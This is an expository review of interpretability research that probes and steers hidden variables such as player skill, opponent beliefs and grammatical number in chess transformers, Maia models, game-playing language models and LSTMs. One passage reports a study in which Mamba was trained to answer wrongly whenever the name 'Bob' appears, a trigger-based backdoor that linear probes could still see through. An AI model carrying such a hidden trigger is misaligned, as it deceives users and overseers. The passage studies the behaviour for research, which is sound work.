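Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned only to predict the next character. They received no ratings, rules or picture of the board. The larger one still made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. Linear probes on its activations identified the contents of a square with 99.6 percent accuracy.

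Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, which is less impressive given that a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a probe could come close without learning anything about the player. If ratings follow a bell curve and half of them fall in that range, always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 207 points. The untrained network's 215 therefore probably reflects how similar the players' ratings were.

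Karvonen then trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, leaving out the players in between.

| Network | Probe accuracy after training | Probe accuracy without training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

Training now makes a difference of about 20 percentage points, good evidence that the networks learned something related to skill. However, sorting players at least 500 points apart is a coarser task than estimating a rating. A network that detected only whether White had made a terrible mistake might sort them quite well, and a test with only two groups can't show whether the network places players on a scale. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen accepts that the probe may have found a feature that mostly correlates with skill. A classifier on the moves,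 like the one in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, would show how well such features can separate the two groups.

The probes for skill were most accurate at the last layer, while those for the board were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and the possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. The probes alone can't confirm this.

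### Adding a skill direction

To test whether the networks use the estimate, Karvonen computed a skill direction in two ways. One was to subtract the probe's weights for low skill from its weights for high skill. The other, which worked better in every test, was to average the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and take the difference:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

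Here h is the residual stream, a running list of 512 numbers to which each layer adds its output. A positive α should raise the skill of play, and a negative α should lower it. In the larger network, the best results came from adding v in layers 11 to 15 and from subtracting it in layers 1 to 15. Karvonen applied the change at every character of the game and kept it small enough that more than 98 percent of moves remained legal.

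In each condition, the networks played 5,000 games against the weakest Stockfish. Some games began normally and others began after 20 random moves. The win rates count a draw as half a win.

| Network and start | No change | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, ordinary | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, ordinary | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
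| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

By the Elo formula, the larger network gained only about 23 points on ordinary boards when Karvonen added the direction, and lost about 490 when Karvonen subtracted it. Some of the gain may come from reporting the best of several settings. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the network already playing about as well as it could, since the average rating in its training games was 1690, above its own strength.

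On randomised boards, the gain was about 230 points. Random openings had reduced the win rate from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. This may be because a network that predicts human games well should predict bad moves after a senseless opening, since strong players don't open that way. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 randomised games as low-skill, which fits this explanation, though the drop could also suggest that the network had learned only superficial patterns. Adding the skill direction restored about half of the lost win rate. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a post about the same experiment, leaves open whether the other half was lost because the positions were unfamiliar or because the intervention was crude.

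### Whether the network really imitated a stronger player

Subtracting the skill direction made the networks lose, but this is weak evidence because almost any damage would do the same. The improvement on randomised boards is much better evidence, because the win rate more than doubled and damage seldom has that effect. The larger network could evidently play these positions better than it did, and something along this direction was limiting its play.

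These networks predict what a player will do. If the direction represents skill, adding it should make their predictions fit the moves of strong players better and those of weak players worse, including the mistakes typical of each group. Karvonen instead measured how often the network won against an engine, which does not quite test this.

A network can also win more without changing its estimate of anyone's skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on games by players rated no higher than 1000, again without giving it the ratings. The network played at a rating of about 1500 when they lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how often it chooses a move other than the most probable one, to near zero. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good move. If 40 percent of them find it and the rest divide equally among six blunders,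 a network that copies those frequencies plays the good move 40 percent of the time, while one that always picks the most common move plays it every time.

The skill direction might have worked in a similar way, by making the predictions more concentrated. This could explain the result only if Karvonen's network drew its moves at random from its predictions, since concentrating them doesn't change which move is most probable. Measuring how concentrated the predictions were before and after the intervention would be an easy way to check this explanation. The direction might also have moved the activations back towards those of ordinary games, which were more common in the network's training data, without affecting an estimate of skill.

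Karvonen reports no comparison with other directions. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why one is needed. It studies pins in a later chess transformer. A pinned piece can't move without exposing its king. A linear probe detected pins far better than the baselines did, and changing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of the position. But a placebo direction, for a king merely in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect at the same strength, even though the two directions were nearly at right angles. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. For skill, a suitable placebo might be a direction for game length or choice of opening.

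Other follow-ups improved the editing method or studied how the network represents the board. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, found that edits to a chess transformer should become exponentially weaker as the input gets longer to keep its output valid, whereas Karvonen had used a constant strength. Mei, in *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, proposed an algorithm such a network might use to compute the board position, but did not address skill.

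### A model that receives the rating

The best predictors of human moves now receive the players' ratings, so they don't have to infer them. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1 percent of human moves, compared with 52.0 percent for Maia-2. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned lists of numbers, one for the weakest play and one for the strongest:

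$$e_k = \left(1 - \tfrac{k}{5000}\right) e_{\text{weak}} + \tfrac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}}$$

Maia-3 represents a rating of 1500 as a mix of 70 percent weak and 30 percent strong, so its designers built in the ordering by skill that a probe would otherwise have to find. Accuracy still rose substantially when the model also received the seven previous positions. Monroe and colleagues note that players form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play, which a rating can't show.

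Maia-2 takes a rating as an input, so Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) could give it the same position with different ratings. In *Playing Dumb*, they tested whether it plays badly at low ratings because it encodes less about the board. Maia-2 has 11 skill settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. An encoder converts the board into eight lists of numbers, two transformer blocks process them, and a final linear layer scores the moves. The rating enters only in the blocks, where it affects how much each list takes from the others.

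The researchers selected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest setting but switches to an engine's top-ranked move at some higher setting. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces or whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders.

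Average probe accuracy was 96.0 percent after the first block and 95.9 percent after the second, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and it hardly varied between skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting scored about 93 percent at the lowest without retraining. At low settings, Maia-2 therefore still encodes threats that its moves do not address.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The encoder never receives the rating, and the blocks add to its output instead of replacing it, so anything the encoder computes can reach the end at every skill setting. Probing the encoder's output would show how many of the 172 concepts are present before the rating has any effect.

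### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's final layer to choose the best move. They trained a separate final layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. In a second experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and strengthened the activations related to a concept.

| Method | Best move found, ratings below 1200 | Best move found, ratings 1800–1999 |
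|---|---|---|
| Original Maia-2 | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features strengthened | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept features strengthened | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Final layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

The 14.4 percent applies only to these selected positions, where Maia-2 always blunders at its lowest setting. Retraining the final layer closed most of the gap, even though the activations entering it were unchanged. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band. The information needed for the better move must therefore be present at low settings, in much the same form as at high ones.

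The choice of positions may have helped the retrained layers. The researchers included a position for a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept and the weak move ignored it. A layer trained on threats to a piece on e5 could therefore gain accuracy by favouring moves that rescue whatever piece is on e5. The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on positions chosen for other concepts. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer learned to act on its own concept, but a preference for certain moves would have the same effect. A single layer trained on all 71 concepts would have to work out which one mattered, as a chess player does.

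The steering experiment used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Jiao and colleagues multiplied up to 20 features associated with a concept by a factor of 2 to 20, then converted the result back into activations. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7 percent, while the accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point. This shows that Maia-2's original final layer can respond to the concepts when their features are strong enough.

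The random control is less demanding than it seems, because multiplying an inactive feature by 20 still gives zero. If 100 of the 16,384 features in the list were active in a position, a random choice of 20 would include an active one only about one time in nine. A fairer test of whether the concept itself matters would choose random features from among the active ones and match the size of the resulting change.

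Jiao and colleagues caution that recovering a good decision by changing the final layer doesn't show where Maia-2 normally produces the weaker one. The final layer has the same weights at every rating and never receives the rating, so the rating must change the activations earlier, in ways that the concept probes barely detect. The concepts also cover only the current position, so a low rating might still impair Maia-2's ability to look several moves ahead.

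How much a network uses a variable can depend on the player it is imitating. Maia-2 encodes a threat at every skill setting, but the threat influences the move much more at high settings. Similarly, an LSTM that predicts a level-0 opponent in rock-paper-scissors might also encode the throw a level-2 player would make. Changing this encoded throw could have no effect on the prediction for the level-0 opponent but a large effect on the prediction for another opponent.

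### From layers to a state that changes over time

Recurrent networks also learn latent variables by predicting what comes next. Karvonen points to an LSTM from 2017 that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A linear probe on its hidden state classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable more accurately than the best methods at the time.

Recurrent networks can also encode information without using it. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained Mamba, a recurrent language model, to answer questions wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared. They fitted linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice, which Mamba answered correctly. On prompts that mentioned Bob, the same probes could still recover the correct answers, even though Mamba answered wrongly.

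Paulo and colleagues also steered Mamba and another recurrent model, with modest effects. They added a direction to the activations passing between layers, as Karvonen did, to the state that the model carries forward in time, or to both. Changing both had slightly more effect than changing either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* instead multiplied selected activations in models of this kind by a constant, which improved performance on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27 percent.

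HaileyStormC's *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess* compared a Mamba model with a transformer of the same size, trained on the same games. Twenty random opening moves lowered Mamba's win rate from 74.9 to 45.6 percent and the transformer's from 71.2 to 42.4, so the recurrent design made little difference. Both win rates fell much less than that of Karvonen's larger network, which HaileyStormC attributes to better training data. White won every game in those data and was never rated below 1300, so the models also had less poor play to imitate, which would fit Karvonen's explanation. However, they also played different opponents from Karvonen's network. HaileyStormC used linear probes to detect the strength of a position and the balance of pieces, not ratings. Adding the difference between activations in won and lost games gave mixed results.

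Mamba still differs from Stepanik's LSTM because it has many layers, like a transformer. In a network with a single recurrent layer, a researcher can only ask in which round and in which part of the state the level becomes readable, not at which layer. Erasing an estimate may also work better in an LSTM. If a researcher erases a transformer's skill estimate at one character, the transformer may rebuild it at the next character from the earlier moves. An LSTM can't rebuild the estimate this way if the intervention covers both its cell state and its hidden state.

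The strength of an intervention is harder to set in an LSTM. A transformer computes new activations for each character, so Karvonen could add the same direction every time. In an LSTM, additions to the cell state build up. If the forget gate stays at f and the researcher adds v every round, the total approaches

$$v + fv + f^2v + \dots = \frac{v}{1-f}$$

With a forget gate of 0.9, adding v every round builds up toward ten times v, which could easily push the network into states that never occur in real games. If the researcher adds v only once, 48 percent of it remains after seven rounds.

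## Language models in repeated matrix games

A language model trained to predict text can play a simple game if the prompt explains the rules and lists the earlier rounds. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu used such prompts to look for models' beliefs about an opponent. They compared probes with baselines, checked the decoded beliefs against Bayes' rule, and steered the models along the probes' directions.

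The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the main game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and the prompt lists the points for all four outcomes. The researchers drew these points at random between 0 and 10 and gave the opponent a fixed probability of playing A. They generated the earlier rounds, up to 30, by having two random strategies play each other. The model therefore chose only the next move, after reading a history of moves it hadn't chosen.

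The study used two other games. In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold a card from a deck of 20, and the hidden variable is an opponent's card. In The Chameleon, four players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The hidden variables are the word and the chameleon's identity.

### Decoding the opponent's strategy and type

The probes were linear and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model named its action. The researchers also asked the model the same questions in words. The probe was more accurate than the model's answer in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers did not train a probe but compared the hidden state with the model's own representations of the candidate words. The probes' advantage may come partly from training, since in the matrix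 games they were trained on 2,600 examples with the correct answers, while the model answered without any examples.

The study's baseline, a linear predictor trained on every past action and the payoff table, did nearly as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy. This is because the strategy is close to the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A.

The baseline's chance-level accuracy on the opponent's type is also easy to explain. The prompt describes two possible opponents, for example one that plays A 28 percent of the time and one that plays it 63 percent of the time. A run of As points to the second type, but would point to the first if the two descriptions were swapped. Predicting the type therefore requires combining the moves with the descriptions, which a weighted sum can't do, so the baseline was bound to fail. A nonlinear predictor would have been harder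 to beat.

The description-length method of Voita and Titov gives better evidence. Hidden states from early layers didn't shorten the code for the opponent's type. Those from layer 40 of Llama shortened it by a factor of 1.85, from one bit per label to about 0.54. The factor was 1.82 for Qwen3 and only 1.20 for gpt-oss. Computation between the early and later layers evidently makes the type easier to read. Sobotka and colleagues report no probe on an untrained copy for comparison.

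They then made the type harder to infer. In the two-step version, each type has one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds. In the three-step version, the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type. The model has to work out each type's equilibrium strategy, estimate the opponent's actual strategy from the moves, and match the two. For the larger models, probe accuracy was above 75 percent with one step and below 65 percent with two. With three steps, accuracy stayed level or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe and of the models' own answers fell similarly.

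Some of the decline could reflect weaker evidence rather than harder reasoning. In the paper's example of the three-step version, the two types play A about 51 and 70 percent of the time in equilibrium. After eight rounds, an ideal observer would identify the right type 72 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the types that play A 28 and 63 percent of the time. The researchers don't report how accurate an ideal observer would be in their games. Weaker evidence is less likely to explain the drop from one step to two, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, did better with two steps than with one.

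Llama chose a best response to the opponent's true type in 94 percent of three-step games. This was more often than in one-step games, even though the probe for the opponent's type was least accurate in the three-step games. The researchers suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the moves and payoffs without representing a type. The 94 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how they counted ties. When an opponent mixes A and B in equilibrium, both replies are equally good, and in the paper's example each reply earns an average of 6.37 points against the first type.

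### Comparing belief updates with Bayes' rule

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to test the probabilities that language models assign to text. Sobotka and colleagues extended it to decoded and stated beliefs. Let b̂ be the probability that the model, according to the probe or its own answer, gives each type. When the opponent acts in round t, the log odds of type z over type z′ change by

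$$\hat\Delta_t = \log\frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')} - \log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')}$$

Under Bayes' rule, the change should equal

$$\Lambda_t = \log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}$$

where π is the probability that each type plays the observed action, a. The coefficient is the correlation between the actual and expected changes across many games, calculated separately for each round:

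$$\mathrm{BCC}_t = \mathrm{corr}\bigl(\hat\Delta_t,\ \Lambda_t\bigr)$$

Suppose the opponent plays A 28 percent of the time if it is type 1 and 63 percent if it is type 2. When it plays A, the log odds of type 2 should rise by ln(0.63/0.28), or 0.81, which takes the probability from 50 to 69 percent. If the decoded probability rises only to 60 percent, the log odds have risen by 0.41, half the required amount. If the opponent plays B instead, the log odds should fall by 0.67, which takes the probability from 50 to 34 percent.

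A model that always made half the expected change would still have a correlation coefficient of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. So the researchers also fitted a line to the actual changes plotted against the expected ones. Its slope would be 0.5 for this model and 1 for an exact Bayesian.

In early rounds, the coefficient was much higher for decoded beliefs than for stated ones. By round 10, the coefficient for decoded beliefs had fallen below half its initial value. Llama's slope began near 1 and then declined, so new evidence moved its decoded belief less than it should have. In poker and The Chameleon, the coefficient halved by the third turn. The expected changes in those games are calculated from the language model's own probabilities for each bet or clue, so comparing its beliefs with them tests whether the beliefs fit the model's own expectations.

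An ideal observer who assumes the opponent's level is fixed also locks in, but its slope stays at 1 instead of falling, because each throw still shifts its log odds by the full amount.

A model could also show a falling slope while keeping an accurate running average of the opponent's moves. If the share of As so far is the same, another A changes that share a tenth as much in round 20 as in round 2. The Bayesian log odds depend on the numbers of As and Bs, which are the shares multiplied by the number of rounds. A linear probe can't multiply the share by the round number, so its updates could shrink even if the hidden state contained both. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the coefficient also fell for stated beliefs, which don't depend on a probe.

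In another experiment, a probe trained to read the opponent's past moves from Llama's hidden state in round 15 learned the first and latest moves fastest and the middle ones slowest. An ideal observer would give equal weight to all the moves of an opponent with a fixed strategy, because their order is irrelevant. However, a move that is easier to decode doesn't necessarily have more influence on the model's belief.

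### Steering the belief and counting the payoff

To test whether the models use the decoded beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues steered the hidden state along the probe's weights towards a different opponent strategy. They then compared the model's action probabilities with those it produced when the opponent had that strategy. This tests whether the behaviour matches what the new belief should produce, which the win rates in Karvonen's chess experiment did not test.

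In the matrix games, steering moved the models closer to the target behaviour in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Steering performed at about chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers attribute the failure in The Chameleon to using a steering direction taken from the model's word representations instead of a trained probe. They report no comparison with random directions in any game.

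The 70 percent may understate how much the models use their beliefs. In half of all randomly drawn payoff tables, one action is better regardless of what the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A good player would choose B whatever it believed about the opponent, so steering that belief should not change the choice. An experiment limited to games where the best action depends on the opponent's strategy would be more informative.

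The researchers also calculated what the models would have earned by always best responding to the decoded strategy. This approach would have beaten their own play in about 95 percent of games. Llama's play covered only 34.4 percent of the distance from random choice to the best possible play, and best responding to the decoded strategy would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap.

Most of that gap probably has little to do with beliefs about the opponent. When payoffs and strategies are drawn at random, a player who ignored the history and assumed that the opponent played A half the time would cover about 87 percent of the distance from random choice to the best play. Llama received the whole history and still did much worse, so it must often have chosen badly even when a rough guess about the opponent was enough to choose well.

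A preference for the letter A explains part of this failure. When A was the best response to the decoded strategy, the model often gave it a probability above 90 percent. When B was best, the probability it gave B was much lower on average and varied widely. Listing B before A in the prompt made little difference, so the preference was for the letter rather than for the option listed first.

Putting the decoded belief into the prompt in words changed the models' actions considerably and partly reduced their preference for A, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This fits the same explanation, since a better estimate of the opponent does little to help a player who mishandles the payoffs.

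Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. The share of games in which GPT-5.4 mini would have earned more by responding to its own stated belief was only 8.5 percent with two actions, but 28.1 percent with three. The researchers couldn't probe this model because its hidden states aren't public.

### Why steering had a weak effect

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models have a "belief-action gap", meaning that they contain accurate information about the opponent but often fail to use it to choose good actions. Alternatively, the models may act on a different representation of the opponent, and the probe's direction may be only part of that representation or merely correlate with it.

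The researchers reply that the two explanations are largely the same. Every later part of the network begins by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so it could easily extract anything that a linear probe can. If the model acts on something less accurate, it is still failing to use information available to it. They add that the payoff comparison doesn't depend on steering.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that useful information goes unused. But it doesn't show that the decoded strategy is the model's own belief, or that the model acts against what it believes. The choice of layer for steering also matters. For Llama and Qwen3, the strategy probe worked best at layer 10, the earliest of the six layers tried, and the researchers steered at that layer. Later layers can still attend to the moves in the prompt and re-estimate the strategy, which could undo the change.

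In Llama, the opponent's type suddenly becomes easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action becomes easier to predict between layers 35 and 40, which is some evidence about where the decision forms. We would expect this order if the model used the type to choose its action, but both changes could also depend on some third quantity. Copying in the hidden state, one layer at a time, from a game with the same payoffs but a different history would test more directly whether the model uses the type.

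### Beliefs that change during written reasoning

No published study appears to have probed a language model's hidden state for an opponent's level of reasoning. The closest study, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), followed a model's belief about which kind of opponent it faced. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it acts. It played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five kinds of opponent, including one that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat.

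The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence, asked it a multiple-choice question about the opponent, and recorded the probability of each answer. These output probabilities are closer to Sobotka and colleagues' stated beliefs than to a probe. The model identified the always-cooperating opponent in 2 percent of rounds before any reasoning and in 88 percent afterwards. Accuracy for tit-for-tat hardly changed, from 49 to 51 percent, while the probability of the best action fell from 71 to 35 percent.

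In 94.6 percent of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model misidentified its opponent, its reasoning had included the correct identification earlier. Some of these errors were understandable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects.

The belief usually settled well before the choice of action, and changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than the reverse. Tirapongprasert and colleagues take this as evidence that belief guides action, but the text may simply cover the opponent before the payoffs. They did test influence within the text by removing sentences. In one example, removing a sentence about the opponent's steady cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences that identified the opponent.

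They also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write later. In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared in the lens's output 605 tokens before the model wrote about being exploited. They did not change the activations, but suggest testing whether doing so would correct a wrong belief in the model.

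### Reasoning levels in behaviour alone

Other studies of language models infer reasoning levels or opponent modelling from what the models choose and write, without examining hidden states. *CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices, and *Observer, Not Player* (2025) has a language model watch rock-paper-scissors and forecast the players' strategies.

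Inferring a level from choices is easier if every level chooses differently. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar built such a game for five players in a ring. Each picks a number up to 20 and earns that many points, plus 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If level 0 picks 20, levels 1 to 9 pick 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the sequence sometimes rises, a model can't find every level's choice by subtracting 3 each time.

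When the prompt described the opponents' level, three of the four language models tested chose the right number in 71 to 87 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41 percent, but was within one level of the right answer in 98 percent. It usually got each best response right but took the wrong number of steps.

Given only 30 of an opponent's past moves, the models scored 55 to 66 percent in the ring game, even against the least random opponents. But a model can succeed here without inferring the opponent's level. If the opponent mostly plays 14, the model only has to find the best response to 14, which is 11.

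In the Nash demand bargaining game, accuracy was below 3 percent, but some of the answers marked wrong may have been sensible. Each player claims up to 20 points and receives the claim if the two total no more than 20. Otherwise, the smaller claim earns 80 percent of its value and the larger one earns nothing. Levels 0, 1 and 2 claim 20, 19 and 18. The level-1 opponent's moves are partly random, so it claims 19 only about 41 percent of the time and usually claims less. Against those moves, the claim of 18 that is scored as correct earns an average of 5.9 points, while a claim of 15 earns 10.5, so a model that responded perfectly to the opponent's actual play would be marked wrong.

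In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against bots that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. GPT-5 scored higher than people against every bot, and its scores rose with the bot's level while people's fell. The researchers fitted CHASE, Buergi and colleagues' model of human play, to GPT-5's choices. By the end of a block, the fitted beliefs favoured the bot's true level well above chance. But these beliefs are part of CHASE and were not measured in GPT-5, and a different model of reasoning about opponents fitted GPT-5 better once the researchers allowed for model complexity. A player could also beat the level-2 bot just by learning the pattern in its throws.

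Winning is weak evidence that a player tracks what its opponent believes. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured winning and belief tracking separately, using a hide-and-seek game with the same structure as matching pennies. The opponents were programs whose beliefs about the player the researchers could read exactly. Training Qwen2.5 7B on good choices raised its payoffs against one of these programs, but its reports of the opponents' beliefs were still less accurate than always guessing 50 percent.

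GPT-5.4's own reports of the opponents' beliefs were also less accurate than the constant guess. When Xie and colleagues gave it the true beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3 percent of decisions, up from 66.7 percent, so it was much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one. The models that Sobotka and colleagues tested gained little from having the decoded belief in the prompt. The two results don't conflict, because the true beliefs were more accurate than anything a probe could decode, and GPT-5.4 is a stronger model. Xie and colleagues stress that none of their measures alone identifies the algorithm a model uses.

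Teo (2026) concludes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that the older Qwen 2.5 models retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each kind of game and don't update their beliefs between rounds. In a ten-round game about contributing to a shared pot, people gradually contribute less, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models also kept contributing in the final round, even though the prompt had told them it was the last. This could mean that they never revised their view of the other players, but a model that strongly prefers to cooperate would behave the same way even if it tracked those players accurately.

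## How to test whether the rock-paper-scissors network uses levels

To show that Stepanik's LSTM uses an opponent's level, a researcher would have to change the encoded level while the network runs and check whether the predicted throw changes as the new level requires. This would be easy because the network is small, and other researchers already changed a variable inside a much larger LSTM in 2018.

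### An early experiment on grammatical number

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied how an LSTM language model stores whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In "the keys near the door are", the verb must agree with "keys", although "door" is closer. The network has to keep the subject's number in its hidden state through the words in between, much as a network playing rock-paper-scissors might keep a level from round to round.

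They trained a separate probe at each word from the subject to the verb, then tested every probe at every other word. The table of accuracies is called a temporal generalisation matrix. If each probe works only at its own word, the network keeps changing how it stores the subject's number. If the probes work at each other's words, the form is stable. In sentences that the LSTM handled correctly, probes from the subject and the verb worked poorly at other words, but probes from the words in between worked well at each other's words. Stepanik already had a classifier for each time step, so making this matrix would only require testing each classifier at the other steps. The matrix would show whether a single direction could be used to intervene in many rounds.

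When the LSTM chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened there. They paused the network after the subject, measured the probe's error E, and moved the hidden state and cell state slightly in the direction that reduced it:

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

with η set to 0.5. The network then read the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on verbs rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent for ordinary sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to about three of them. The second amounts to about 18 of 369 and is better evidence.

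The intervention used the correct answer, so it didn't make the LSTM a better language model. But the verb came at least four words after the subject, so the change must have reached the verb prediction through the network's memory. Predictions of other words hardly changed. Giulianelli and colleagues don't report testing a nudge towards the wrong grammatical number or a random nudge of the same size. Both tests would have made the result more convincing.

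Since that experiment, most of this research has moved from LSTMs to transformers, and from nudging a state along a probe's gradient to erasing variables or swapping them between runs. The first follow-up still used the same LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn and found two that mattered far more than the rest. Zeroing one lowered accuracy from 92 to 48 percent on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun before the verb, and zeroing the other lowered it from 87 to 54 percent on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun before the verb.

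Many other units also encoded grammatical number, but only for the most recent noun. A probe fitted to the whole state just after the subject could therefore rely on information that the network is about to overwrite. For rock-paper-scissors, switching off each of the 50 hidden units in turn would be quick and more reliable than inspecting plots for a unit that represents the level.

### Erasing the level

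If a network uses a variable, removing it should make the network's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its directions too, until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common class.
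4. Let the network make its predictions from the altered states and compare them with the originals.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, with the following results when BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
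| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure. The result for phrases depends somewhat on the task. When the word was hidden, as it is in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point.

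Erasing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final layer. For most properties this restored the lost accuracy, so the missing property was enough to explain the damage. The exception was the grammatical relation between words, for which they had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

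A probe for three levels has up to three directions, so 17 rounds of erasure could wipe out the whole hidden state of an LSTM with 50 hidden units. The researcher would need to stop as soon as the level is no longer decodable, erase it from the cell state as well, and measure the next prediction, because the network could recompute the level from later throws.

We can also predict how erasing the level should affect the network's accuracy. Suppose each player's favourite is again that player's last throw. A network that has lost the level but retains information about the favourites should then be correct about a third of the time after a tie, when the favourites coincide, and two thirds of the time otherwise. More general damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

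According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence is strong when removing a state destroys a behaviour, copying the state in from another run restores it, and both effects hold for new examples.

### Swapping one level for another

Copying in a state from another run allows a more specific prediction than erasing one. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might explain the network, matches each of its variables to a part of the hidden state, and tests each match by swapping that part between two runs, which is called an interchange intervention.

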